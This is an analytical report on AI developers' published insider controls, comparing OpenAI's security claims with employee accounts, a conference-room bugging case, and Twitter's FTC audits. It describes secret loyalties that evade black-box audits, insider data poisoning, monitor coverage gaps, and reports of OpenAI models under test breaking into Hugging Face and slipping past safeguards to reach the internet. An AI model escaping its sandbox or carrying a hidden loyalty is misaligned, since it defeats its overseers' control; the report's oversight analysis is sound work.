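# How far to trust AI developers' own statements about their insider controls

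## What AI developers claim about their own insiders

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries, including car-making and health care, have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

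Most of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from testing the model, but some has to come from elsewhere because it concerns the company, such as who can copy the model, who would notice an employee misusing it, and who could stop a chief executive. A developer's insiders are all the people with authorised access to its systems, including contractors, executives and outside evaluators. Insider controls limit what insiders can do, record it, or require someone's approval first. Developers publish descriptions of these controls, which readers outside the company mostly have to take on trust. A self-attestation is an organisation's formal statement about its own practices that nobody outside the organisation has checked.

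### Where the company enters the argument

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for a hypothetical model. The objective is to keep the probability of the model causing 1,000 or more deaths in a single event below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence consists of reports on the model's dangerous capabilities. The scope limits the case to a deployment in which anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's interface, while an AI assistant monitors for violations of the usage policy and flags them to a member of staff. A reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise.

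The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on the result. Buhl and colleagues allow the reviewer to be internal or external, a choice that greatly affects the review's value. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for a hypothetical developer. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires a model that can do substantial AI research to have a safety case approved by both a governance board and a third-party organisation. Without serious review, the safety case becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument.

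The imaginary case includes a member of staff who is easy to overlook. Someone has to hold that job, read the flags and have the power to act on them, and no test of the model shows whether anyone does.

A safety argument depends more heavily on the company when it rests on the model's obedience. Suppose a developer shows that its model reliably does what its authorised operators ask and resists everyone else. The model is then safe only if no operator asks for something catastrophic, or if something stops an operator who does. Tests can support the claim that the model is obedient, but the claim that no insider can misuse it needs evidence about the organisation, such as its access lists, logs and rules about who signs what. Making the model more obedient does not support this second claim, and in one respect it makes matters worse, because a model that never refuses its operators is no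 longer an obstacle to a malicious one.

A developer could instead train the model to refuse harmful requests from insiders too, which would hinder casual misusers. But developers also keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safeguards, for testing and research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had helpful-only snapshots alongside the standard model during training. Anyone who controls training can also train the model to stop refusing.

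Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable and opaque an AI system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. They read an earlier paper on open problems in AI safety cases as implying instead that arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for systems of low capability. Feakins and colleagues seem plainly right about obedient models, because a more capable one can do more for whoever commands it.

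### The thief, the misuser and the leader

The most familiar insider threat is theft, usually of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Insiders don't have to break in first, because they already have valid credentials and know the systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) illustrates this with the US prosecution of a Google employee whom the government accused of taking AI trade secrets to start a company in China. Insiders may also use cruder methods. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

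An employee can also do harm without stealing anything, and might use a model without safeguards to attack a target or tamper with the model itself. The TrojAI report lists hidden triggers and poisoned training data among the things that insider access makes easier. It also mentions an intern who, according to a Chinese news outlet cited by Reuters, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that an insider need not be senior to do this kind of damage.

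The form of tampering that worries researchers most is the secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models built with narrow loyalties and examined with five black-box auditing methods, which probe a model's behaviour without examining its internals. The general result was that the loyalties evaded the audits. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses "integrity" to mean the absence of any secret or unauthorised modification. If tests of the finished model can miss a loyalty, much of the assurance that nobody planted one must come from control over who had access to the training process. A developer's statement about that control is again a claim about the organisation, and confidence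 in its safety test results depends on that claim, because a model with a hidden loyalty may pass the tests.

A chief executive or head of research may be able to bypass controls openly by deciding who counts as authorised, granting exceptions, rewriting the policy, or moving the colleague whose signature it requires. In company accounting, management override is the term for senior people bypassing controls they are responsible for. Such a leader could order staff to train a model to be loyal to him, or reserve the strongest model for a private bid for commercial or political power. A scheme of that size used to need many willing people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but it needs fewer if AI systems do most of the work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore advises developers to adopt "zero-trust" governance for the training pipeline, under which nobody is exempt from controls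 because of rank, including executives.

Controls against theft work poorly in this case. The two-person rule, for example, requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action before it takes effect. This constrains a junior engineer well enough, but it constrains an executive only if the second person can refuse without losing their job.

### Four kinds of published claim

Developers' claims about insiders concern access restrictions, logging and monitoring, approval and governance procedures, or culture. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes all four kinds of claim. OpenAI published it on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

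On access, OpenAI states that it protects unreleased model weights with encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. This is the most concrete of the four claims, and it mainly concerns insiders who might steal the weights. It leaves open how many people have access, who may approve a request, whether the requester can choose the approver, and how skilled an insider the controls could stop. Anthropic has published such a limit. Two of its 2026 risk reports, as summarised in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), cover non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated insiders or nation states. That limit is more informative to a reviewer than several more listed controls would be.

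OpenAI describes internal monitoring for anomalous activity as a way to spot insider risks early, but its most exact published figures are for monitoring coding agents. Carlucci and colleagues cite its report that an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic, with review about 30 minutes later. That would include an employee who misuses a coding agent but not one who copies a file by hand, so a safety case would be wrong to quote 99.9% as coverage of insiders. The amount of human attention behind a monitor also matters. According to the same paper, people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries of flagged activity a week.

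Of the controls developers describe, approval and governance procedures are the ones that ought to constrain the leader. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, with recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. The advisory group, several named officers or "executive leadership" may propose changes to the framework itself. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material changes then go to a board committee "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days. The passage is headed "Update and approval process", but it doesn't state that the committee must approve a change before it takes effect. Such approval may be required, but a reviewer worried about a leader who rewrites the rules would want that in writing.

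The claim about culture is only that the security programme "promotes security awareness across the organization" and that staff undergo screening and regular training. An auditor could count training sessions but would struggle to measure awareness. Such claims will probably become more common, because METR's template, which draws mainly on the EU code, has a separate heading for "promotion of a healthy risk culture". Although vague, they deserve attention, because when an executive sets a procedure aside, the remaining check is whether staff will object.

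OpenAI offers some evidence beyond its own word. It lists penetration tests, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent accountant tests a company's controls over a period. But it does not say which controls the auditors tested or what they found, so for an outside reader the sentence about multi-party approval is still close to a self-attestation.

### Duties with no named owner

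Carlucci and colleagues asked whether the published documents describe a complete system of control, with somebody responsible for each part, but not whether the controls work. They combined Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with system cards, risk reports and enacted law to describe one generic developer. They then applied a safety engineering method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which checks who takes each control action and what feedback that person receives. Where the sources did not cover governance, they recorded an absence rather than guessing.

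The exercise produced about 50 items. The record was fairly dense on technical enforcement: access controls, restricted environments for AI agents, monitoring, code review. Higher up it thinned out. The researchers found no named executor for four control actions:

- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
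- reporting incidents

California law requires the risk assessment and the summaries, so outsiders could reasonably expect to see who is responsible for them. The sources name a role that can authorise temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw a deployment.

For insider risk, the most important gaps in the published record are who owns the access policy and who has the power to pause a model. Access software enforces whatever permissions it is given, and the record does not show who is responsible for limiting them. It also does not show whether the person who could pause a model reports to the person they might need to overrule.

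The finding has limits, most of which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. The companies may have internal owners they have not named publicly. The developer in the study is a composite, so the gaps cannot be attributed to any one of the three firms. Other analysts might have drawn the control structure differently, and the team used a language model to help parse the material, then reviewed its output manually. OpenAI's newer governance framework, not among the study's listed sources, does assign responsibility for compliance with the California act, but to a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, rather than an identifiable person or team.

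### Why outsiders cannot check

Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full account of which activity goes unmonitored, or which employees hold exceptions, would help a thief. But secrecy can also spare developers embarrassment over weak controls. Carlucci and colleagues propose two tiers of disclosure, with aggregate or redacted figures for the public and full operational data for a designated auditor under confidentiality. How much confidence an audit could give would depend on its depth, which the proposed AI Assurance Levels would grade on a four-step scale.

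A developer's honest and accurate description of its controls can also become wrong within a few months. The developer can replace a model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. OpenAI commits to assessing its framework at least once every 12 months, which is a long interval in this industry.

Written procedures can also differ from daily practice, a gap that safety researchers describe as work as imagined versus work as done. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this gap could develop. Staff grant permission exceptions, which accumulate. Somebody removes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything real. Review requirements stay the same while the volume of AI-written code grows. Each decision is defensible on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures and loosen control. The researchers worked from public documents, so this is a plausible mechanism, not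 an observation of any company.

Auditors deal with this gap by assessing design effectiveness, which is whether a control would work if people followed it, separately from operating effectiveness, which is whether people did follow it over a period. For a two-person rule on copying model weights, an auditor assessing the design would ask whether the approver must be independent of the requester, whether anyone can copy the weights by another route, and who can suspend the rule. To assess the operation, the auditor would take the copies made over, say, six months and check that each had a valid approval dated before the copy was made.

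A published policy gives some evidence about how a developer's controls are designed and almost none about how they operate. It is strong evidence only if developers with working controls are much more likely to publish it than developers without them, and either kind can easily write a sentence about multi-party approval. Evidence about operation would look more like the figures that Carlucci and colleagues want auditors to collect: the time from alert to intervention, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. Developers hold those records, and outside a formal audit, their own employees are best placed to know what the records contain.

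## OpenAI: the company's account of its internal security and its employees' account

OpenAI has published descriptions of its internal security since at least 2024. In the autumn of 2026, some of its employees gave reporters a less flattering account, and US prosecutors charged one of its engineers with bugging an executive meeting room. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's statements about its insiders with evidence from other people. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's firmest claims concern access to model weights, while the employees talked mostly about code, internal documents and the monitoring of model tests.

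### What the company has claimed

The most specific claims come from OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), a June 5 post about the clusters it uses to train models. A service called AccessManager sends each access request to the approvers that company policy specifies. Access to storage that holds model weights needs more than one approver and expires after a set period unless renewed. The network blocks outgoing traffic to any destination not on an approved list, which should make it hard to send the weights out. Changes to the code that runs the clusters also need more than one approver. OpenAI added that an outside consultancy had tested the environment by trying to break in, but did not name the firm or give the results. OpenAI also deliberately withheld its detection methods and allowed for exceptions where research needed them.

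An auditor could check most of this against access records. Some later statements are grander and harder to check. *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, online by May 2025, promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to OpenAI's systems and models. It said monitoring and auditing would keep access "tightly controlled and rigorously enforced", but gave no details of the monitoring or auditing.

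In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on models that could cause severe harm, OpenAI says it designs its security practices to protect against internal as well as external adversaries. For models at the highest danger level, called Critical, its approach must also withstand malicious insiders. Employees may report suspected breaches of the framework under a separate whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate the reports. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision on each release, and may decide without the group. The board can reverse his decisions.

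OpenAI first gave a model, Astra, the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI was concerned that malicious people might use the model and that the model might act without authorisation. Against malicious people it listed refusals, software that detects abuse, and stricter treatment of accounts that look risky. These measures are suited to controlling customers but would do little against an employee who could run Astra without them, and the post did not explain what would stop such a person. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had mentioned encrypted weights, restricted network access and extra monitoring in August. Those measures address theft, and perhaps some misuse by staff, but a reviewer could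 not tell from the list whether they meet the framework's standard for insiders.

### The shared code repository

The Reuters report of November 2026, which NDTV carried in full, is based on accounts from five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff had been warning senior leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar point under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

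Their most concrete complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The monorepo was so dense that an intruder might once have given up on it, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

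OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. This narrows the complaint without denying it. The complaint doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about the weights, since none of the five people, as Reuters reported them, said that an employee could reach the weights without approval. OpenAI had also described separate, restricted storage for weights two years before Reuters asked. Both statements come from the same company, so one can't confirm the other, but the earlier one shows that OpenAI did not invent the distinction in response to Reuters.

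The employees' account of access to code and documents conflicts with the company's. In its 2024 post OpenAI listed "algorithmic secrets" among the things it had to protect and set a goal of "least privilege", meaning that people get only the access their work requires. An engineer who can read about other teams' sensitive projects has more access than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI tightened its rules after the Chinese company DeepSeek was accused of using OpenAI's models to build competing ones. Employees could then open only the projects for which they had clearance. That rule can't have covered everything if anyone with code access could still see into many projects. OpenAI probably restricted its most sensitive work and left much else open. One of Reuters' sources agreed with the company that it has restricted access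 to sensitive work, which is stronger evidence than the company's own statement.

Parts of this anonymous account may be years out of date. Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, in which researchers test models. OpenAI says that it now does, which does not contradict their account of the past. The monorepo, though, still existed in July 2026. That month three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and gained access to internal systems, including the monorepo. An outsider who takes over employees' accounts can often see what those employees see, so the break-in was also a rough test of how much an insider could reach. Reuters did not report that Hacktron came close to accessing the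 weights.

All of this concerns reading code, but an insider has to change something to sabotage a model or plant a secret loyalty. None of the sources disputes OpenAI's 2024 claim that infrastructure changes need more than one approver. The closest they come is saying that employees often modified the sandboxes and other tools and that nobody consistently tested those changes for security problems, but a colleague may still have approved them.

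In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. According to Fzone's *Hack vývojářů z OpenAI vyvolává mnohé obavy*, a Czech summary of reporting by The New York Times, executives told staff and the board that April but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be a private individual. The case is a reason not to take a developer's silence as a good sign. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is consistent with its claim that the weights were elsewhere, but also with the employees' complaint, since details worth stealing were in channels that every employee could read.

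In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one source in a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Nobody else has confirmed the figure. If it is right, it is better evidence of effort than a policy document, because it took those engineers off other work. It also suggests that management thought the existing infrastructure needed a lot of work. Management may have come to that view because OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

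Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider risk team, which guards against leaks of its technology. OpenAI confirmed the changes. It may have dismissed them to rebuild the team rather than shrink it, so readers can't infer much about its controls without knowing who took over the work.

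On November 2, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to challenge the company's defences. This could produce good evidence about break-ins, but it would test insider controls only if some of the researchers started with an ordinary employee's account and permissions.

### Warnings about the monitoring of model tests

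In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported for The New York Times in September 2026 that two employees had emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the full report in DT Next. The employees said no additional security protocols followed.

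The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than recollection. But people who leak emails choose which ones to leak, and the claim that nothing followed rests on the employees' word. The Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, did not deny the exchange in the comments the paper printed. He said that the company takes concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, and that it recognises "a need to move faster".

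OpenAI had by then conceded much of the employees' point. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was models deployed internally and the largest runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It had not monitored all the other training and test runs in which models could use tools. The 99.9% coverage that OpenAI reports for internal coding agents does not measure how much of this other work was monitored, and the Hugging Face attack came out of a cybersecurity evaluation.

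OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. This added cost may help explain why managers with a release date would put monitoring off, though the executives reportedly mentioned only speed.

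Even this more detailed description needed testing. In August OpenAI said that it had started to isolate its riskier workloads from the internet, so that one compromised component would not be enough to let a model out. In September, as DT Next reported, the company disclosed that its latest model had got through new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that nobody had noticed at the time. The August statement may still have been true, because OpenAI had claimed only to have started the work, but a reviewer who counted the new isolation as a working control would have been wrong within weeks.

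These failures concerned models acting on their own, so they don't directly contradict any claim about employees. They matter for insider risk because an employee could also misuse a model during a test run that nobody watches. OpenAI also reported in August that it was reducing "standing privileges", meaning access rights that are always active. Its 2024 promise of expiring permissions covered only sensitive resources, so the two statements are compatible, but a reader of the 2024 promise might have assumed that less of this work remained.

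OpenAI's handling of the emails bears more directly on insider controls. OpenAI promises in its framework to investigate reported breaches, but the employees may not have alleged one. The 2025 framework did not clearly require OpenAI to monitor every test, and the employees wrote to executives and may not have used the formal channel. OpenAI could have kept its written promise and still dismissed a warning that turned out to be right. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. The reporters did not name the executives who answered the emails, so outsiders can't tell whether the people responsible for the release date also judged the warning.

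### The recorder in the conference room

On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors' account remains an allegation.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the department's announcement, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. The room had no camera at the time, the Associated Press reported in Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, but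 cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him nearby about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera, which on October 5 recorded him entering and checking behind the television. That day security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. FBI agents arrested him on October 9.

Prosecutors also allege that he asked an internal productivity tool about office addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, he also used an employee AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, his home country, and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, a UA.News article relaying Fortune, mentions access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

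Officials at first suggested something close to espionage. On October 19 a judge refused Alfozan bail after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. By late November that theory looked weaker. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors objected that their investigation was not finished. On November 24 the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" for the moment, Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports. Prosecutors said at that hearing that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings,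 and that his computer held trade-secret material. His trial is due to begin on January 20, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

When the case became public, OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. The reported evidence doesn't contradict this, because an engineer may have trade-secret material on his computer for legitimate reasons, and the material might not be source code. The case also doesn't test the approval rule for weights, because restrictions on storage can't protect what executives say aloud in a meeting.

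The company's promise of tightly controlled and rigorously enforced access is harder to believe if the allegations are true. They describe a man who entered an executive room without authorization and used the company's own software to help work out who would be meeting whom. If the AI tool showed him only what his permissions allowed, many other employees could have looked up the same information, which is close to what Reuters' five sources complained about. If it showed him more, the tool itself bypassed the access controls. The logs evidently helped investigators afterwards, but the reported filings mention no alert from his queries before staff found the recorder.

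OpenAI's staff responded well once they had found the device. They connected it to an employee, filmed him returning to the spot, and called in the FBI, which the company had not done in 2023. Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job", which seems a fair description of the response. How much credit the programme deserves for the discovery depends on why somebody looked behind the television. It would deserve credit if staff were making a scheduled search for listening devices, but not if a technician found the device by chance while fixing a loose cable.

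Someone may also have been recording OpenAI unnoticed for longer than the two days between installation and discovery. That would be the case if any of the dozens of alleged meeting recordings were made before September 28. Finding one recorder also doesn't establish how many others a search would miss. OpenAI could estimate that by hiding harmless devices in its meeting rooms and counting how many its staff find.

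## Twitter and SolarWinds: public statements about access controls put to the test

Reporters and their unnamed sources have done most of the outside checking of OpenAI's statements so far. Government agencies with the power to demand internal documents checked the statements of Twitter and of SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software. Both companies had told the public that they restricted access to sensitive data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, put Twitter under an order in 2011 and then received outside assessments of its security every two years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds in 2023 over a statement on its website. No court decided whether either company's access controls matched its description, so the two cases are mainly useful as evidence of how outside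 checks work.

### The 2011 order

Twitter (now X) assured users that it had "administrative, physical, and electronic measures" to protect their information from unauthorised access. The FTC alleged that hackers nonetheless gained administrative control of the service twice between January and May 2009. They could read private tweets, reset any user's password and tweet from any account, according to Hunton's *FTC Accepts Final Settlement with Twitter*, a law firm's summary. In its complaint, the FTC blamed the breaches partly on Twitter's decision to give almost every employee administrative control for about three years, which meant a hacker needed only one employee's password.

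The settlement bars Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about its security. It also required Twitter to set up a comprehensive security programme and adjust it as tests or changes in the business revealed new risks. Part III of the FTC (2011) order required a "qualified, objective, independent" professional to assess the programme initially and then every two years, for ten years according to Hunton. On paper this is much stronger than self-attestation, because a regulator imposed the duty and an outside professional had to check the programme.

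### What Zatko alleged

In July 2020, attackers tricked Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, then used an internal tool to take over prominent accounts. That November, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", to run its security. Chief executive Parag Agrawal fired him in January 2022. That July, lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, sent Zatko's disclosure to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department, and the press published it on August 23.

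Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's 7,000 employees could reach sensitive user data with little monitoring, according to Fortune's *Twitter whistleblower Peiter Mudge Zatko hands Elon Musk legal ammunition* (2022). He attributed this to engineers working directly in "production", the live system with real customer data. Companies usually give engineers a separate copy of the system, with invented data, for building and testing. Twitter's engineers had access to users' private messages as part of the job, even if they had no interest in them.

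CNN (2022) reported that after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Zatko worried that an employee who sympathised with the rioters might manipulate the platform, and he tried to restrict access to production. He alleged in the disclosure that he then learned he couldn't, because every engineer had some access and nobody logged what they did with it. If he was right about the logs, their absence was a bigger problem than the excess permissions, because Twitter could not have shown that its engineers had behaved well even if all of them had.

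He also accused Twitter of never complying with the 2011 order and of misleading the FTC, including about whether it deleted the data of people who closed their accounts. Twitter replied that its internal workflows deactivate such accounts and start a deletion process. It would not say whether it typically completes that process, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

The filing was 84 pages long according to The Washington Post, and around 200 with supporting exhibits according to CNN. Congressional committees received a redacted copy, which then went to reporters, so the public, unlike the agencies, could not check every allegation against the document behind it. In September 2022 Zatko repeated his main allegations under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where knowingly lying would have been a crime.

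Twitter called the allegations "riddled with inaccuracies" and said that it had tightened security since 2020 and had rules about who could access its systems, according to Columbia Journalism Review. An unnamed person familiar with Zatko's time there told the Post that the company had investigated his claims and found them sensationalistic and without merit. This finding deserves little weight because Twitter was investigating itself and the result reached the public through an anonymous source. In more detailed answers carried by KION, Twitter said that automated checks keep laptops with outdated software out of production and that code needs records and review before it changes the live product. Both controls are useful, and code review partly addresses the fear that a rogue engineer could alter the platform, but neither shows how many employees could look at user data.

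Zatko had reasons to exaggerate. He believed that Twitter had fired him in retaliation, and SEC rules offer whistleblowers legal protection and a possible financial reward. But he had run the department he was describing, and any agency could check his figure by asking for a list of accounts. Twitter could have published its own count to discredit him. It did not, which is modest evidence that the true number would have embarrassed the company, though a company facing three agencies often says little on its lawyers' advice.

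### The Saudi agent

Two weeks before the disclosure became public, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had handled Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. Prosecutors proved that he took a luxury watch and several hundred thousand dollars from a Saudi official and looked up private details of accounts that criticised the kingdom. They also charged a colleague, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, with looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia that December after Twitter confronted him, and did not stand trial with Abouammo. According to the FBI, neither man needed users' private data for his work.

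The case against Abouammo is the best-tested evidence about access at Twitter, because defence lawyers could challenge it and a jury had to be sure. It concerns 2014 and 2015, so it can't confirm what Zatko said about 2021. But it establishes that while Twitter was under the order, an employee in media relations could open a dissident's private records and sell them. CNN also reported a later allegation from the disclosure that the US government had warned Twitter that at least one employee was working for another country's intelligence service. It was not clear whether Twitter had acted on the warning.

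### Why the assessments hadn't surfaced it

Twitter responded to the charge that it had broken the order by citing the third-party audits on file at the FTC, according to CNN's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*. It added that Zatko had taken no part in that work and did not fully understand it. The FTC has released a heavily redacted copy of one of the audits, PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Twitter, Inc.'s Information Security Program*, which covers the two years to September 12, 2019. PwC, a large accounting firm, concluded that the programme had operated "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that Twitter protected consumers' private information.

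Part of the explanation may be that controls got worse after the period PwC covered, which ended 14 months before Zatko arrived. Twitter also grew from about 4,500 employees to some 7,000 between the report and the disclosure. But the FTC had complained of wide access in 2011, and the Saudi case revealed it in 2015, so it would be surprising if Twitter had solved the problem by 2019 and then let it return.

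The form of the assessment probably explains more. PwC gave an auditor's attestation, a signed opinion on whether a statement by Twitter's management was correct. Twitter's general counsel had signed the statement, and PwC judged it against the programme it described. Twitter had chosen the programme's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27002, and added its own criteria. PwC did assess whether the framework was suitable and whether the safeguards addressed the risks. But the standard, as PwC itself explains, is not prescriptive. Each company assesses its own risks and chooses safeguards accordingly. A company that doesn't regard its engineers as a serious risk may therefore run its programme well even though the programme hardly limits them.

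PwC used inquiry, observation and inspection, meaning it interviewed staff, watched them work and examined records. Suppose one safeguard required a manager to approve every request for access to user data. An assessor could draw 25 requests from the files, find a manager's approval on each, and report that the safeguard worked. All 25 approvals might be genuine even if managers had approved access for half the workforce. The test would not show how many people had access, which was the subject of Zatko's allegation. To check that, an assessor would have to count those people and find out how many had any use for the data.

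The scope was also narrower than the phrase "comprehensive information security program" suggests. The FTC had ordered Twitter to protect nonpublic information about consumers. In January 2021, Zatko worried that an engineer might tamper with what the platform showed people. An engineer could do that without touching such information, so the order barely covered that risk, if at all. PwC also disclaimed responsibility for Twitter's interpretation of privacy and security law.

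According to the public copy, Twitter had only an interim head of information security from the start of the period until November 2018, and the permanent head reported to the head of engineering. An assessor might have given this more weight, because the person responsible for restricting engineers worked for the person whose projects the restrictions would slow down.

PwC may have found the problem. A table of safeguards, tests and results takes up 55 of the report's 85 pages, with extra explanation wherever a control failed a test, which auditors call an exception. The FTC withheld the table's contents from the public copy, and PwC had written the report only for Twitter's management and the FTC. Some of those pages might describe engineers with too much access, even though PwC's overall opinion was favourable, because that opinion applied only "in all material respects". In that case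 the FTC had the information and didn't act on it, and the failure would be the regulator's, not the audit's. For anyone else, the public copy amounts to one favourable sentence, which Twitter could cite as proof of compliance. PwC's assessment for 2015 to 2017 has the same structure.

Zatko told the senators that the FTC was in over its head and was letting companies grade their own homework. The homework comparison is a little unfair to PwC, which did do some testing, but it reasonably describes an arrangement in which the company writes the statement, selects the criteria and hires the examiner.

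### What regulators did next

The largest penalty came before the disclosure and had a different cause. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to secure their accounts. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order*, it also agreed to replace the 2011 order and must now send copies of the assessments and reports required by the new one to the Justice Department, a second agency and one with prosecutors on its staff. Since 2019, the FTC's data-security orders have usually required assessors to identify the evidence behind each conclusion, including their own sampling, and not to rely on management's assertions.

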